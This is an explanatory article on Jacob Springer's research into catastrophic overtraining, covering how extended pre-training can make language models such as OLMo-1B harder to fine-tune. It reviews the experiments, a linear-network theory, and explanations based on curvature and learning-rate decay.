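# Jacob Springer on catastrophic overtraining and how hard language models are to fine-tune

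## Who is Jacob Springer, and what question does the work address?

Jacob Mitchell Springer is a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how the first stage of a language model's training affects what developers can do with the model afterwards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) challenged the common assumption that the longer a model trains on general text, the better it will be once someone has adapted it to a purpose. In their main example, OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, scored over 2% worse on several standard tests after adaptation when its general training had used 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than 2.3 trillion.

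Springer's adviser is Aditi Raghunathan, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on the robustness of machine-learning systems. Raghunathan co-authored every paper from 2023 to 2025 listed under Jacob Mitchell Springer in dblp, a computer science bibliography. By May 2026 Springer was advising too. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up about preventing the damage, credits Springer and Raghunathan with equal advising and lists both at Carnegie Mellon.

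### Training a language model

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch, they adjust the weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. The number of tokens used in this stage is the token budget. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Most companies keep theirs private, but a few research projects publish them, so outsiders can experiment on the model as it was after one or two trillion tokens, for example, without paying for the pre-training.

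The loss measures a model's error. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average this over a large text. They often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss. Lower values are better for both measures. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

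To reduce the loss, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate η scales each update. A high learning rate makes fast progress but overshoots, so developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which is called decay or annealing. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore differ in the learning rate when they were saved as well as in the number of tokens they were trained on.

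A base model, which has only been through pre-training, continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training covers everything developers do to the weights next, including reinforcement learning and compression. Fine-tuning, the part most relevant here, uses the same kind of update as pre-training but on a much smaller, targeted dataset, such as worked maths problems or examples of instructions and good replies.

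Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could do before, because the gradient comes only from the new data and nothing in the update protects earlier abilities. A model fine-tuned on code, for example, may write better Python but answer science questions worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and because of it they need two scores for every fine-tuned model. In the 2025 paper, Springer and colleagues call these "in-distribution" (ID) performance, measured on the fine-tuning task, and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) performance, measured on ten general benchmarks of reasoning, question answering, common sense and knowledge. For their smallest models, where test scores are noisy, they use perplexity for both. They measure ID perplexity on unseen examples of the fine-tuning data, and OOD perplexity on ordinary web text as a sign of how much of the original knowledge survives.

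One of the paper's authors restates the two goals more plainly in a blog post, *Don't Just Train for Performance*. A model should be plastic, meaning it learns the new task easily, and robust, meaning it keeps its old abilities. A model that is both is adaptable. The post describes a student who fine-tunes Gemma-2B, a small open model, on 2,000 maths word problems with solutions written as short Python programs. The fine-tuned model solves a sample problem but wastes tokens by copying the question into a comment at the top of its program. The student deletes all such comments from the training data and starts again, but the new model still writes them, presumably because of its pre-training. The author concedes that other settings would have removed the comments and admits to not having tried very hard to find them. The example shows what "hard to fine-tune" means in practice, because a standard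 procedure fails to make a trivial change of format. It is not evidence about longer pre-training, since it involves only one model at one token budget.

### From adversarial images to forgetting

Springer's earlier papers are about other kinds of models and other problems, but a recurring theme is that the way a network is trained has lasting effects that its ordinary test score does not reflect.

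One of them dates from 2021, when Springer worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It is about adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person barely notices, but in a way that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker can compute such a change only for a network whose weights are known, and the change usually fails on other networks when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) instead computed the attack on classifiers that had been through adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial images up to a set strength. They chose a very low strength.

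The share of successful attacks rose from 40.0% to 78.8% against VGG16, a standard classifier, and from 3.9% to 33.4% against a vision transformer, a classifier of a quite different design. Making the source network still more robust eventually reduced the success rate again. Springer and colleagues offer an explanation based on features, the patterns in an image to which a network responds. Slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network the researchers tested, whereas two ordinary networks may share few. The researchers suggest that this overlap also explains why slightly robust networks make better starting points for further training on new tasks. Springer's later work returns to the question of which kind of training produces a good starting point, as opposed to a good score.

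Springer's work then moved to language models with *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, a 2023 preprint by Suhas Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that dblp also lists at a major conference in 2024. A prompt seldom states its task outright, so a model has to infer it from the text. According to the paper, models forget because fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data, so they apply the new behaviour where the old one belonged. If so, a model that scores lower after fine-tuning may still have the ability in its weights. The 2025 paper instead attributes the damage to how sensitive the weights are to any change. A fine-tuned model could have both problems.

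### Sharpness-aware minimization

The third strand supplied a tool that Springer's group would later use against overtraining. If the loss is the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights, training moves toward low ground. This can be a narrow ravine, where a small sideways step raises the loss steeply, or a broad valley, where the same step hardly changes it. Sharpness is the steepness of that rise. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method (SAM) that favors broad valleys by minimizing the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the weights.

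Finding that worst point exactly would cost too much, so SAM approximates it, and every update has two steps. The first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, along the gradient, to a place where the loss is worse:

w̃ = w + ρ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

The second computes a new gradient at this displaced point w̃, returns to the original weights, and updates them with it:

w ← w − η∇L(w̃)

The program uses the displaced weights only to compute the gradient, then discards them. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, so training takes roughly twice as much computation.

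SAM often produces better models, but researchers have disputed for years whether flatness is the reason, because sharp solutions sometimes do well on new data and flat ones sometimes do badly. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) instead studied how SAM affects the features a network learns. Ordinary training favors simple features, so when either of two features is enough to get the answer, the network learns the easier one well and the harder one poorly. To isolate this effect, they built a toy problem in which each example carries two clues to the same answer. A straight line can separate the classes using the first clue, but the second requires a curve that follows a spiral. Networks trained with SAM learned both clues, while those trained the ordinary way neglected the spiral.

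They trace this to two effects of the uphill step. It evens out the influence of the training examples, so those the network already classifies correctly still contribute to the update, and it lowers the effective learning rate for features the network has already learned well. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they tested how well a simple classifier could read each feature from the trained network. The error on the harder feature fell from 20.9% with ordinary training to 15.1% with SAM, while the error on the original task fell only from 4.7% to 4.3%. But on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the harder feature improved by about two points, no more than the variation between repeated runs. When Watts and colleagues applied SAM to language-model pre-training in 2026, they returned to its original aim of flatness, because a model in a flat region of the loss should lose less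 performance when fine-tuning changes its weights.

Springer has also worked on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare the meaning of passages. Springer, Adlakha and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* that machine-written training data improves performance on scattered datasets and can reduce it on others.

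### Why developers train small models for so long

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how best to divide a fixed amount of pre-training computing power between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that the two should be balanced at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The field calls this the Chinchilla ratio, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

Developers have since gone far beyond this ratio. For Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, the recommended budget is 7 billion × 20, or 140 billion tokens. Springer and colleagues put the model's actual budget at 1.8 trillion, about 13 times as many. For Llama-3-8B, the recommended budget is 160 billion tokens and the actual budget was 15 trillion, about 94 times as many.

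Meta had good reason to exceed the ratio, which minimises the loss for a given amount of training computation but leaves out the computation needed to use the model afterwards. As a rule of thumb, the computation for training grows with parameters multiplied by tokens, while the computation for producing each token of output grows with parameters alone. The computing power that went into Llama-3-8B could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, in line with the ratio. That model would probably have been better, but it would have needed nearly ten times as much computing power for every reply. In their plain-language summary for ICML, Springer and colleagues say that developers train past the usual amount of data to keep models small and efficient for later use. Base models also keep improving long after they pass the ratio, though more and more slowly.

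The practice rests on the assumption that whatever improves the base model also improves the fine-tuned one. If that is true, a developer can compare pre-training runs by the base models' scores and leave fine-tuning for later. Otherwise, the run with the best base model may be the wrong one to release, and the developer can only find out by fine-tuning the candidates and comparing the results. In a workshop abstract, Springer and colleagues call the assumption "in fact false". In the ICML version, they write more cautiously that extended pre-training "can" make models harder to fine-tune, which is a claim about some models and some tasks.

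Springer and his coauthors call this failure catastrophic overtraining. It occurs when pre-training a model beyond some token budget lowers its performance after its weights are later changed. The later change is usually fine-tuning, but the definition also covers compression and random noise. The inflection point is the budget at which the decline begins, although mathematically it is a maximum, since performance rises up to it and falls after it. Performance can be measured in-distribution or out-of-distribution, and the same model can decline on one test while improving on another.

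Catastrophic overtraining differs from two more familiar problems, overfitting and forgetting. An overfitted model does worse on new text because it has fitted its training data too closely, but catastrophic overtraining can begin while the base model is still getting better at new text. Forgetting is measured against the model's own state before fine-tuning, whereas catastrophic overtraining is a comparison between two fine-tuned models, one of which was pre-trained for longer. Suppose that longer pre-training raises a base model's score from 60 to 62, and that fine-tuning lowers the shorter-trained model's score by 3 points and the longer-trained model's by 6. They finish at 57 and 56, so the extra pre-training has made the fine-tuned model worse. If the longer-trained model had lost only 4 points, it would have finished at 58 and still been the better model, despite forgetting more than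 the shorter-trained one.

The worry is about training a model on more text while keeping its number of parameters fixed, which is how developers make the small, cheap models that other people most often fine-tune. *Don't Just Train for Performance* accepts that there is plenty of evidence that models with more parameters are both more plastic and more robust.

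## Does longer pre-training make a fine-tuned model worse?

Springer and colleagues first looked for catastrophic overtraining in models that other groups had trained and released along with checkpoints from pre-training. They used OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B, and LLM360-Amber, which has about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned six checkpoints of each model on the same data and compared the results. If longer pre-training always helps, the scores after fine-tuning should keep rising from one checkpoint to the next.

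### Fine-tuning the public checkpoints

The experiments used three sets of fine-tuning data. Anthropic-HH has about 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers trained only on the preferred replies, so this was ordinary instruction tuning, not training on human preferences. They also drew 200,000 random examples from TULU, a larger collection of instructions and answers. LLaVA is a recipe for joining a language model to an image-recognition model and training the combination to answer questions about pictures.

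For each checkpoint, the researchers tried several learning rates, seven for the text datasets and five for LLaVA, and kept the one with the best ID performance. For instruction tuning, they measured ID performance with AlpacaEval, in which a stronger language model judges how often a model's replies beat a reference model's. The usual reference is GPT-4, but these small models lost to it so often that the differences between them were hard to see. The researchers instead used a weaker reference, a model of the same design fine-tuned on the same data, so AlpacaEval scores can't be compared across models or datasets.

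The result in the paper's abstract comes from OLMo-1B. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance was about the same as that of the checkpoint pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many. Before fine-tuning, the model improved on every test as pre-training continued. The researchers also report that performance eventually declined with longer pre-training when they fine-tuned on TULU.

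But the evidence for the turning point is thin. The OLMo-1B checkpoints had seen 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.35 and 3.09 trillion tokens, so only the last one lies beyond the peak. The researchers put the threshold at about 2.5 trillion, but they tested nothing between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion. Each score is an average over three fine-tuning runs, which reduces the effect of chance in fine-tuning, but all six checkpoints come from a single pre-training run. The learning rates were widely spaced, with a fivefold jump from 0.00001 to 0.00005, so the search may have come closer to the best rate for one checkpoint than for another, which could matter when the differences are 2% or 3%.

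Fine-tuning on images gave mixed results. OLMo-1B's score on questions about images kept rising with pre-training up to 3 trillion tokens, but the fine-tuned model got worse on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. On ARC and two other general tests, the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned one widened, which means more forgetting but not necessarily a lower final score. The PIQA result is open to question because the researchers chose the learning rate for the image score alone. A developer who cared about both abilities could use a lower rate, give up some of the later checkpoint's advantage on images, and perhaps recover the PIQA score. That objection doesn't apply to the Anthropic-HH result, where the later checkpoint was also worse on the target task.

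### No reversal at 7 billion parameters

In the preprint, Springer and colleagues say they did not observe catastrophic overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at budgets up to 3 trillion tokens, with the same fine-tuning and tests. Their OLMo-2-7B checkpoints go up to 3.9 trillion tokens, but that statement covers only the first 3 trillion. The Amber checkpoints end at 1.3 trillion. The ICML version keeps the graphs for both larger models in an appendix but omits the paragraph about model size from its main text, so readers could easily miss that the headline result comes from the smallest of the three public models.

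One possible reason for the difference is that the larger models were trained on much less text for their size. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B has been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, while a 7-billion-parameter model has been trained on about 430. Amber's last checkpoint is below 200. If the ratio of tokens to parameters determined when the decline begins, a 7-billion-parameter model would begin to decline at roughly 16 to 18 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, would fall a little short of that point.

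These figures are extrapolated from one model, and the assumption behind them may be wrong. Larger models might tolerate more or fewer tokens per parameter. The preprint leaves open whether the decline would appear in 7-billion-parameter models at larger token budgets. The inflection point also depends on how much fine-tuning changes the weights, as the smaller experiments below show, so no single ratio of tokens to parameters could predict it for every use.

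### The learning-rate confound

Another problem with the public checkpoints is that comparing them can't separate the effect of training on more text from the effect of learning-rate decay. The OLMo-1B checkpoint at 3.09 trillion tokens was also further along in its learning-rate decay than the one at 2.35 trillion.

The confound is a particular problem for OLMo-1B because its pre-training ended at about 3 trillion tokens, so the only checkpoint past the peak is also the one at the end of the decay. The AI chip company Graphcore notes in a summary on its research site that unfinished decay in the earlier checkpoints could create the appearance of catastrophic overtraining. Springer and colleagues acknowledge the confound and designed their next experiments to remove it.

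Springer and his coauthors trained models from scratch with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters (not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back). They trained models of each size on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of web text from C4, a public collection. Each token budget had a separate run that lowered the learning rate to zero, so the finished models of a given size differed in how much text they had seen but not in their final learning rate.

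These models are tiny, but some of them trained on more tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B did. At 128 billion tokens, the 30-million-parameter model had trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter and the 15-million-parameter model on more than 8,000. Most of the results below are for the 30-million-parameter model. The researchers measured general ability by perplexity on unseen C4 text.

### Adding random noise

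The simplest experiment involves no fine-tuning at all. The researchers added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the model became:

w̃ = w + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here w is the pre-trained weights and ε is the noise, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Σ describes the spread of each layer's weights before pre-training began, and γ sets the overall strength of the noise, from 0.0025 to 0.04. Scaling by Σ keeps the noise in proportion across layers. Because Σ comes from the untrained model, a given γ adds the same amount of noise whether the model has seen 4 billion tokens or 128 billion.

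At each strength, the same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. This is progressive sensitivity. It does not by itself make longer training harmful, because the base model is improving at the same time. The perplexity after the change is the sum of two terms, both of which depend on the token budget T:

P_after(T) = P_base(T) + D(T)

As the pre-training budget T grows, P_base, the perplexity of the undisturbed model, falls and D, the damage from the noise, rises. Early in training P_base falls faster than D rises, so more text lowers P_after, the perplexity of the disturbed model. Later P_base falls more slowly than D rises, so more text raises P_after. Suppose that doubling the budget lowers P_base by 2 points and raises D by 1 point. P_after then falls by 1 point. If the next doubling lowers P_base by only 1 point and raises D by 3 points, P_after rises by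 2 points. The inflection point is the budget at which the two rates are equal, and a graph of P_after against T is U-shaped.

The researchers found this U shape, and stronger noise moved its lowest point to smaller budgets. With weak noise, performance may not decline until the budget is very large. A model can therefore become steadily more sensitive without showing catastrophic overtraining at any budget that developers use.

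### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Random noise is a crude stand-in for fine-tuning, which moves the weights in directions that depend on the new data. Springer and colleagues next fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including maths problems, Python code and several classification tasks. To compare pre-training budgets fairly, they held the learning rate fixed so that fine-tuning would change each model by about the same amount. They have no formal justification for this, but they found that the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the amount of pre-training.

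The results matched those of the noise experiment. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised C4 perplexity more in models pre-trained on more tokens. At high enough rates, the final perplexity fell and then rose as pre-training continued, and this inflection point came earlier at higher rates. The researchers excluded learning rates that completely destroyed a model's general ability from these graphs, so the pattern does not come only from extremely aggressive fine-tuning.

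Perplexity on the fine-tuning task also sometimes followed a U-shaped curve. This is more surprising than extra forgetting, since the model was being trained on that task. But higher learning rates also tended to improve results on the task, up to a point. A developer can't simply protect the model by choosing the lowest rate, because the model may then fail to learn the task.

### Fine-tuning at the best learning rate

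In practice, developers try several learning rates for each model and choose the one that works best on the task. A model that has become more sensitive may do well with a lower rate, which would offset some or all of the damage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, choosing the rate for each token budget by in-distribution (ID) performance. They tried up to 27 rates, a much finer search than the one for the public models.

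The results depended on the dataset. In the table, "worse" means that perplexity eventually rose as pre-training continued, for the 30-million-parameter model.

| Fine-tuning dataset | What the model learns | ID perplexity | General (C4) perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems and solutions | No decline reported | Worse |
| Starcoder-Python | Python code | No decline reported | Worse |
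| SIQA | Questions about social situations | No decline reported | No decline reported |
| MR | Whether a film review is positive | No decline reported | Worse |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | Worse | Worse |
| TREC | What kind of answer a question calls for | Worse | No decline reported |

Tuning the learning rate therefore removed some, but not all, of the declines that appeared at fixed rates. RTE was the only task on which both measures got worse. The GSM8K result measures how well the model learned to predict the text of maths problems and solutions, and nobody tested whether it could solve the problems.

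Springer and colleagues explain the differences by how the best learning rate changes as the token budget grows, and they distinguish three cases:

- If the best rate stays the same, the model's growing sensitivity has its full effect, and both ID and general performance eventually decline.
- If the best rate falls slowly, ID performance can keep improving while general performance declines, because the lower rate offsets only part of the extra damage.
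- If the best rate falls quickly, the changes to the weights shrink fast enough to make up for the sensitivity, and both measures keep improving.

RTE fits the first description, SIQA fits the last, and GSM8K, Starcoder-Python and MR fit the middle one. TREC fits none of them, since its ID perplexity got worse without a reported worsening in general perplexity. The scheme is useful for thinking about the trade-off, but a developer can't use it to predict the outcome for a new dataset. The developer would need to know in advance how fast the best rate falls, and the experiments only measure that afterwards.

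A developer can also pick a learning rate below the one that works best for the fine-tuning task. This can delay the decline in general performance, but the model does worse on that task. The right choice depends on the product. A company that wants a narrow code-completion tool may not mind if the model forgets some history, but a general assistant has to keep its other abilities.

In the small models, longer pre-training can do harm even when every run ends at the same learning rate, so differences in final learning rate cannot fully explain catastrophic overtraining in general. They could still account for part of the decline in OLMo-1B, which has over ten times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. Although every small-model run ends at a learning rate of zero, longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, and a rival explanation traces the fragility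 to learning-rate decay.

### How general is the effect?

The researchers presented the work in a spotlight talk at a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". In the workshop abstract, they described catastrophic overtraining as "both fundamental and universal" and predicted increasingly severe damage, across a wider range of tasks, as token budgets grow. The ICML abstract contains neither statement.

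The body of the ICML version still conjectures that progressive sensitivity is universal. This is a weaker claim than saying catastrophic overtraining is universal, because every model could become more sensitive with training while many kept improving after fine-tuning, as happened with SIQA. The experiments support the conjecture across several small model sizes and ten datasets, but not the stronger claim, since careful tuning prevented catastrophic overtraining in some cases and the preprint reports none in the larger OLMo model at the budgets described.

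### Evidence from other experiments

A group in Montreal and Toronto found a related effect in a study of how easily training goes off course. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a model, changed the weights of one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They removed all other randomness, so any difference at the end came from that one change. Then they measured the loss barrier between the two finished models:

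barrier = max over α of [ ℓ(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − αℓ(w₁) − (1 − α)ℓ(w₂) ]

w₁ and w₂ are the two sets of weights, ℓ is the training loss, and α runs from 0 to 1, tracing a straight line between the two models. A barrier near zero means the copies ended up in the same low-loss region, while a high barrier means the small change led fine-tuning to a different region, with higher loss in between.

Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on GSM8K from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Later checkpoints had higher barriers. They also tested MultiBERT, a re-creation of an older Google language model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. The last checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. This fits the idea that long pre-training can make a model easier to disturb.

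It does not show that the fine-tuned models are worse, though. On all five tasks, MultiBERT's accuracy after fine-tuning was highest for the checkpoint with the most pre-training. On QNLI, the task of judging whether a passage contains the answer to a question, accuracy rose from 84% to 89% and then 91%, even though the last checkpoint was the least stable. The OLMo-1B experiment also has the same learning-rate confound, because it uses public checkpoints from the same pre-training run. In small image classifiers, longer pre-training made fine-tuning more stable, so the trend does not extend to every kind of network.

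A different kind of evidence comes from quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. This rounds the weights, changing them all slightly. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a finished model does more damage the more text it was trained on, and that past some point, extra pre-training makes the compressed model worse. According to the Graphcore summary, this effect may be related to catastrophic overtraining. Rounding closely resembles the noise experiment, and in its simple form it involves no fine-tuning data and no learning rate that could be badly chosen. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because Kumar also co-wrote the 2025 paper on overtraining.

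## Why would longer pre-training make a model more fragile?

In the small-model experiments, the same disturbance did more damage after longer pre-training, but the experiments don't show why. One guess is that a small model has limited capacity, so the better its weights fit the pre-training text, the more of that fit it has to give up to learn something new. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found evidence that capacity isn't the whole explanation. They fine-tuned copies of four models, each with about a billion parameters, at a range of learning rates. When they compared copies with equal loss on the fine-tuning data, those fine-tuned at higher learning rates scored lower on general tests. All copies of a model had the same capacity and fitted the new data equally well, so the extra forgetting came from how they were fine-tuned.

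Springer and his coauthors looked for the cause in a network simple enough to analyse exactly.

### Learning features one at a time

The network in Springer and colleagues' theory has two layers and computes y = W₁W₂x, where x is a list of d numbers and W₁ and W₂ are d × d matrices of weights. Pre-training trains the product W₁W₂ to match a fixed target matrix. Any such matrix scales its input by some amount along each of d perpendicular directions, then rotates or reflects the result. The scale factors are the matrix's singular values. The paper calls them features, and they stand in for patterns in the training data, the largest of which matter most. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in the matrix entries, so a feature of size σ that the network hasn't learned yet adds σ² to the loss.

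If the weights start out tiny, the network learns the largest features first. Let s be the strength the network currently gives to a feature whose true strength is σ. The training equations reduce to

ds/dt = 4s(σ − s)

The factor s appears on the right because each layer's update is multiplied by the other layer's weights. While s is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to σ, so a feature half as strong takes about twice as long to appear. Longer pre-training therefore adds weaker and weaker features to a network that already has the strong ones.

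Fine-tuning gives the network a new target with the same directions but different strengths. The equation keeps the same form, and when s is zero, so is its rate of change. Fine-tuning therefore changes only the features the network has already learned, and the others stay at zero however useful they would be for the new task. In practice an unlearned feature starts slightly above zero, and the proof assumes that fine-tuning ends before the feature has time to grow.

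Feature n has strength pre_n in pre-training and ft_n in the fine-tuning task. The researchers add a penalty of strength λ that pulls the network towards its pre-trained state. The strength of each learned feature settles at a weighted average of the two, (ft_n + λpre_n)/(1 + λ), which differs from its pre-trained strength by (ft_n − pre_n)/(1 + λ).

Now compare a network that has learned n features with one that stopped at n − 1. Learning feature n removes pre_n² from the pre-training loss. Fine-tuning then moves the feature away from its correct value and adds the square of the distance. After fine-tuning, the extra feature has changed the pre-training loss by

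((ft_n − pre_n)/(1 + λ))² − pre_n²

The first term is extra forgetting. It can't be negative, so forgetting never decreases as the network learns more features, which is progressive sensitivity. The second term is what the network gained by learning the feature. If the first term is larger, the extra pre-training has made the fine-tuned network worse at its original task. That happens when ft_n is more than (2 + λ) times pre_n.

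In this illustration, whose numbers are not from the paper, four features have pre-training strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and fine-tuning strengths of 9, 6, 5 and 4.

| Features learned | Pre-training loss before fine-tuning | Pre-training loss after, λ = 0 | Pre-training loss after, λ = 1 | Fine-tuning loss, λ = 0 | Fine-tuning loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 21.25 | 77 | 77.25 |
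| 2 | 5 | 10 | 6.25 | 41 | 42.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 4.5 | 16 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 23 | 5.75 | 0 | 5.75 |

The base network improves with every feature it learns. After fine-tuning without the pull, it performs best with two features and then gets worse, because the new task requires the third feature at 2.5 times its old strength and the fourth at 4 times. Setting λ = 1 raises the threshold from 2 to 3, so only the fourth feature does harm and the network performs best with three. However, with all four features learned, the network with the pull stops halfway and keeps a fine-tuning loss of 5.75, while the network without it fits the new task perfectly.

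A theorem in the appendix of the March 2025 preprint gives the turning points in the opposite order, which would mean that a stronger pull makes the decline start earlier. This looks like a mistake, because the inequality in the theorem's own proof supports the main text. In the introduction to the ICML version, Springer and colleagues again say that regularization, the general name for such penalties, can delay the decline.

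The fine-tuning loss in the table falls with every feature learned, with or without the pull. The theory therefore explains why a model might forget more after longer pre-training, but not why it would do worse on the task it has just been fine-tuned for. This means it doesn't explain OLMo-1B's lower AlpacaEval score, the most striking part of the 2025 results. Good replies may draw on general abilities that fine-tuning has damaged, but the linear network doesn't include that effect.

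The theory also depends on how the two tasks are related. Extra pre-training does harm only when fine-tuning makes weak features much too strong. If the new task doesn't use a feature, ft_n is zero, and fine-tuning without the pull erases the feature. The two terms in the formula then cancel exactly, and the network is no worse off than if it had never learned the feature. It is not obvious that fine-tuning a language model strengthens weak features in a comparable way. Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining "inevitable" without regularization, but their theorem applies only if, beyond some point, every remaining feature is several times stronger in the new task than in the old one.

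### Curvature

Random noise leads to a similar trade-off in the linear network. If noise of variance γ² disturbs every weight, learning feature n changes the expected pre-training loss by

pre_n(2dγ² − pre_n)

Noise in one layer passes through the weights of the other, so each feature the network learns adds another path for noise to reach the output. A feature is worth learning only if its strength is above 2dγ². In the example, d is 4, so a noise variance of 0.375 makes the threshold 3, and the decline begins after two features. Stronger noise raises the threshold, so the decline starts earlier, as it did in the experiments on small language models. If the noise is weak enough that even the weakest feature is above the threshold, there is no decline.

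In other words, every feature the network learns makes the loss rise more steeply around its weights. Nobody can list the features of a real language model in this way, but researchers can measure the steepness. Watts and colleagues approximate the pre-training loss near the base model by a parabola, which gives

forgetting ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, ‖Δ‖ is its length, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the pre-training loss. κ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of Δ. The approximation omits the term for the slope of the loss because the slope is small after long pre-training.

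Forgetting therefore grows with the square of the distance but in proportion to the curvature. If longer pre-training doubles the curvature, moving the weights about 0.71 times as far during fine-tuning causes the same forgetting. Since the distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate in the 2025 experiments, lowering the rate by about 30% would offset the doubled curvature, provided the model still learned the task. This helps explain why the results for different datasets depended on how quickly the best learning rate fell as pre-training continued.

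Watts and colleagues checked the formula on models with 60 million parameters, pre-trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rose with the number of pre-training tokens, as it should if the explanation is right. This curvature depends on both the base model and the direction it moves in during fine-tuning, and that direction also changes with the base model.

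The formula was less accurate at predicting how much the models forgot. Its predictions were close for small token budgets and low fine-tuning learning rates, but at higher values of either, it usually predicted a higher loss than the researchers observed, so they treat it as a rough upper limit.

In the 2025 preprint, Springer and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. They took small models pre-trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens and moved their weights along a straight line, either in a random direction or towards a version fine-tuned to classify news articles. The parabola matched the true loss near the starting point but was substantially too low further out. They concluded that rising curvature is not enough to explain the damage from large changes, and that progressive sensitivity is a broader phenomenon.

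The two sets of experiments used different model sizes, pre-training text and fine-tuning data, any of which might explain the disagreement. The disagreement matters to anyone hoping to prevent the damage by making base models flatter. If the formula overestimates forgetting, it gives an upper limit on the damage, and lowering the curvature lowers that limit. If it underestimates forgetting, a model could be flat where fine-tuning starts and still forget a great deal once its weights move a little further away. According to both papers, the formula works best for small changes, whereas catastrophic overtraining is most severe for large ones, so curvature is better evidence for why sensitivity grows than for how large the damage will be.

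### Learning-rate decay

In the linear network, curvature rises during pre-training because the network keeps learning. Rofin and colleagues instead argue that learning rate decay drives catastrophic overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone.

Their argument starts from a limit on how steep a valley gradient descent can settle in. When a single weight moves along a parabola with curvature h, each update multiplies its distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. The distance shrinks if h is below 2/η, but above that every step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than before, so training can't stay in the valley. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks tend to move into steeper regions until their highest curvature reaches about 2/η, where it hovers. They called this the edge of stability.

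Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the limit tenfold, so training can settle in valleys that were previously too steep. The exact limit applies to plain gradient descent on a whole dataset. Language models train on random batches, with optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that this kind of training behaves the same way.

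To find out, they measured the sharpness of public checkpoints from five language models. Computing the curvature directly was impractical for models this large, so they added very weak noise to the weights and measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed. This measure closely followed the true curvature in a 14-million-parameter model, which was small enough for them to compute both.

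Two of the five models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), are especially informative because their learning-rate schedules help separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of decay. Most models lower the rate gradually over nearly all of pre-training, so the token count and the decay advance together. The developers of SmolLM3 and Apertus held the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only near the end. In both models, sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the decay began. If more tokens were enough to make a model sharper, sharpness should have risen during the constant phase too.

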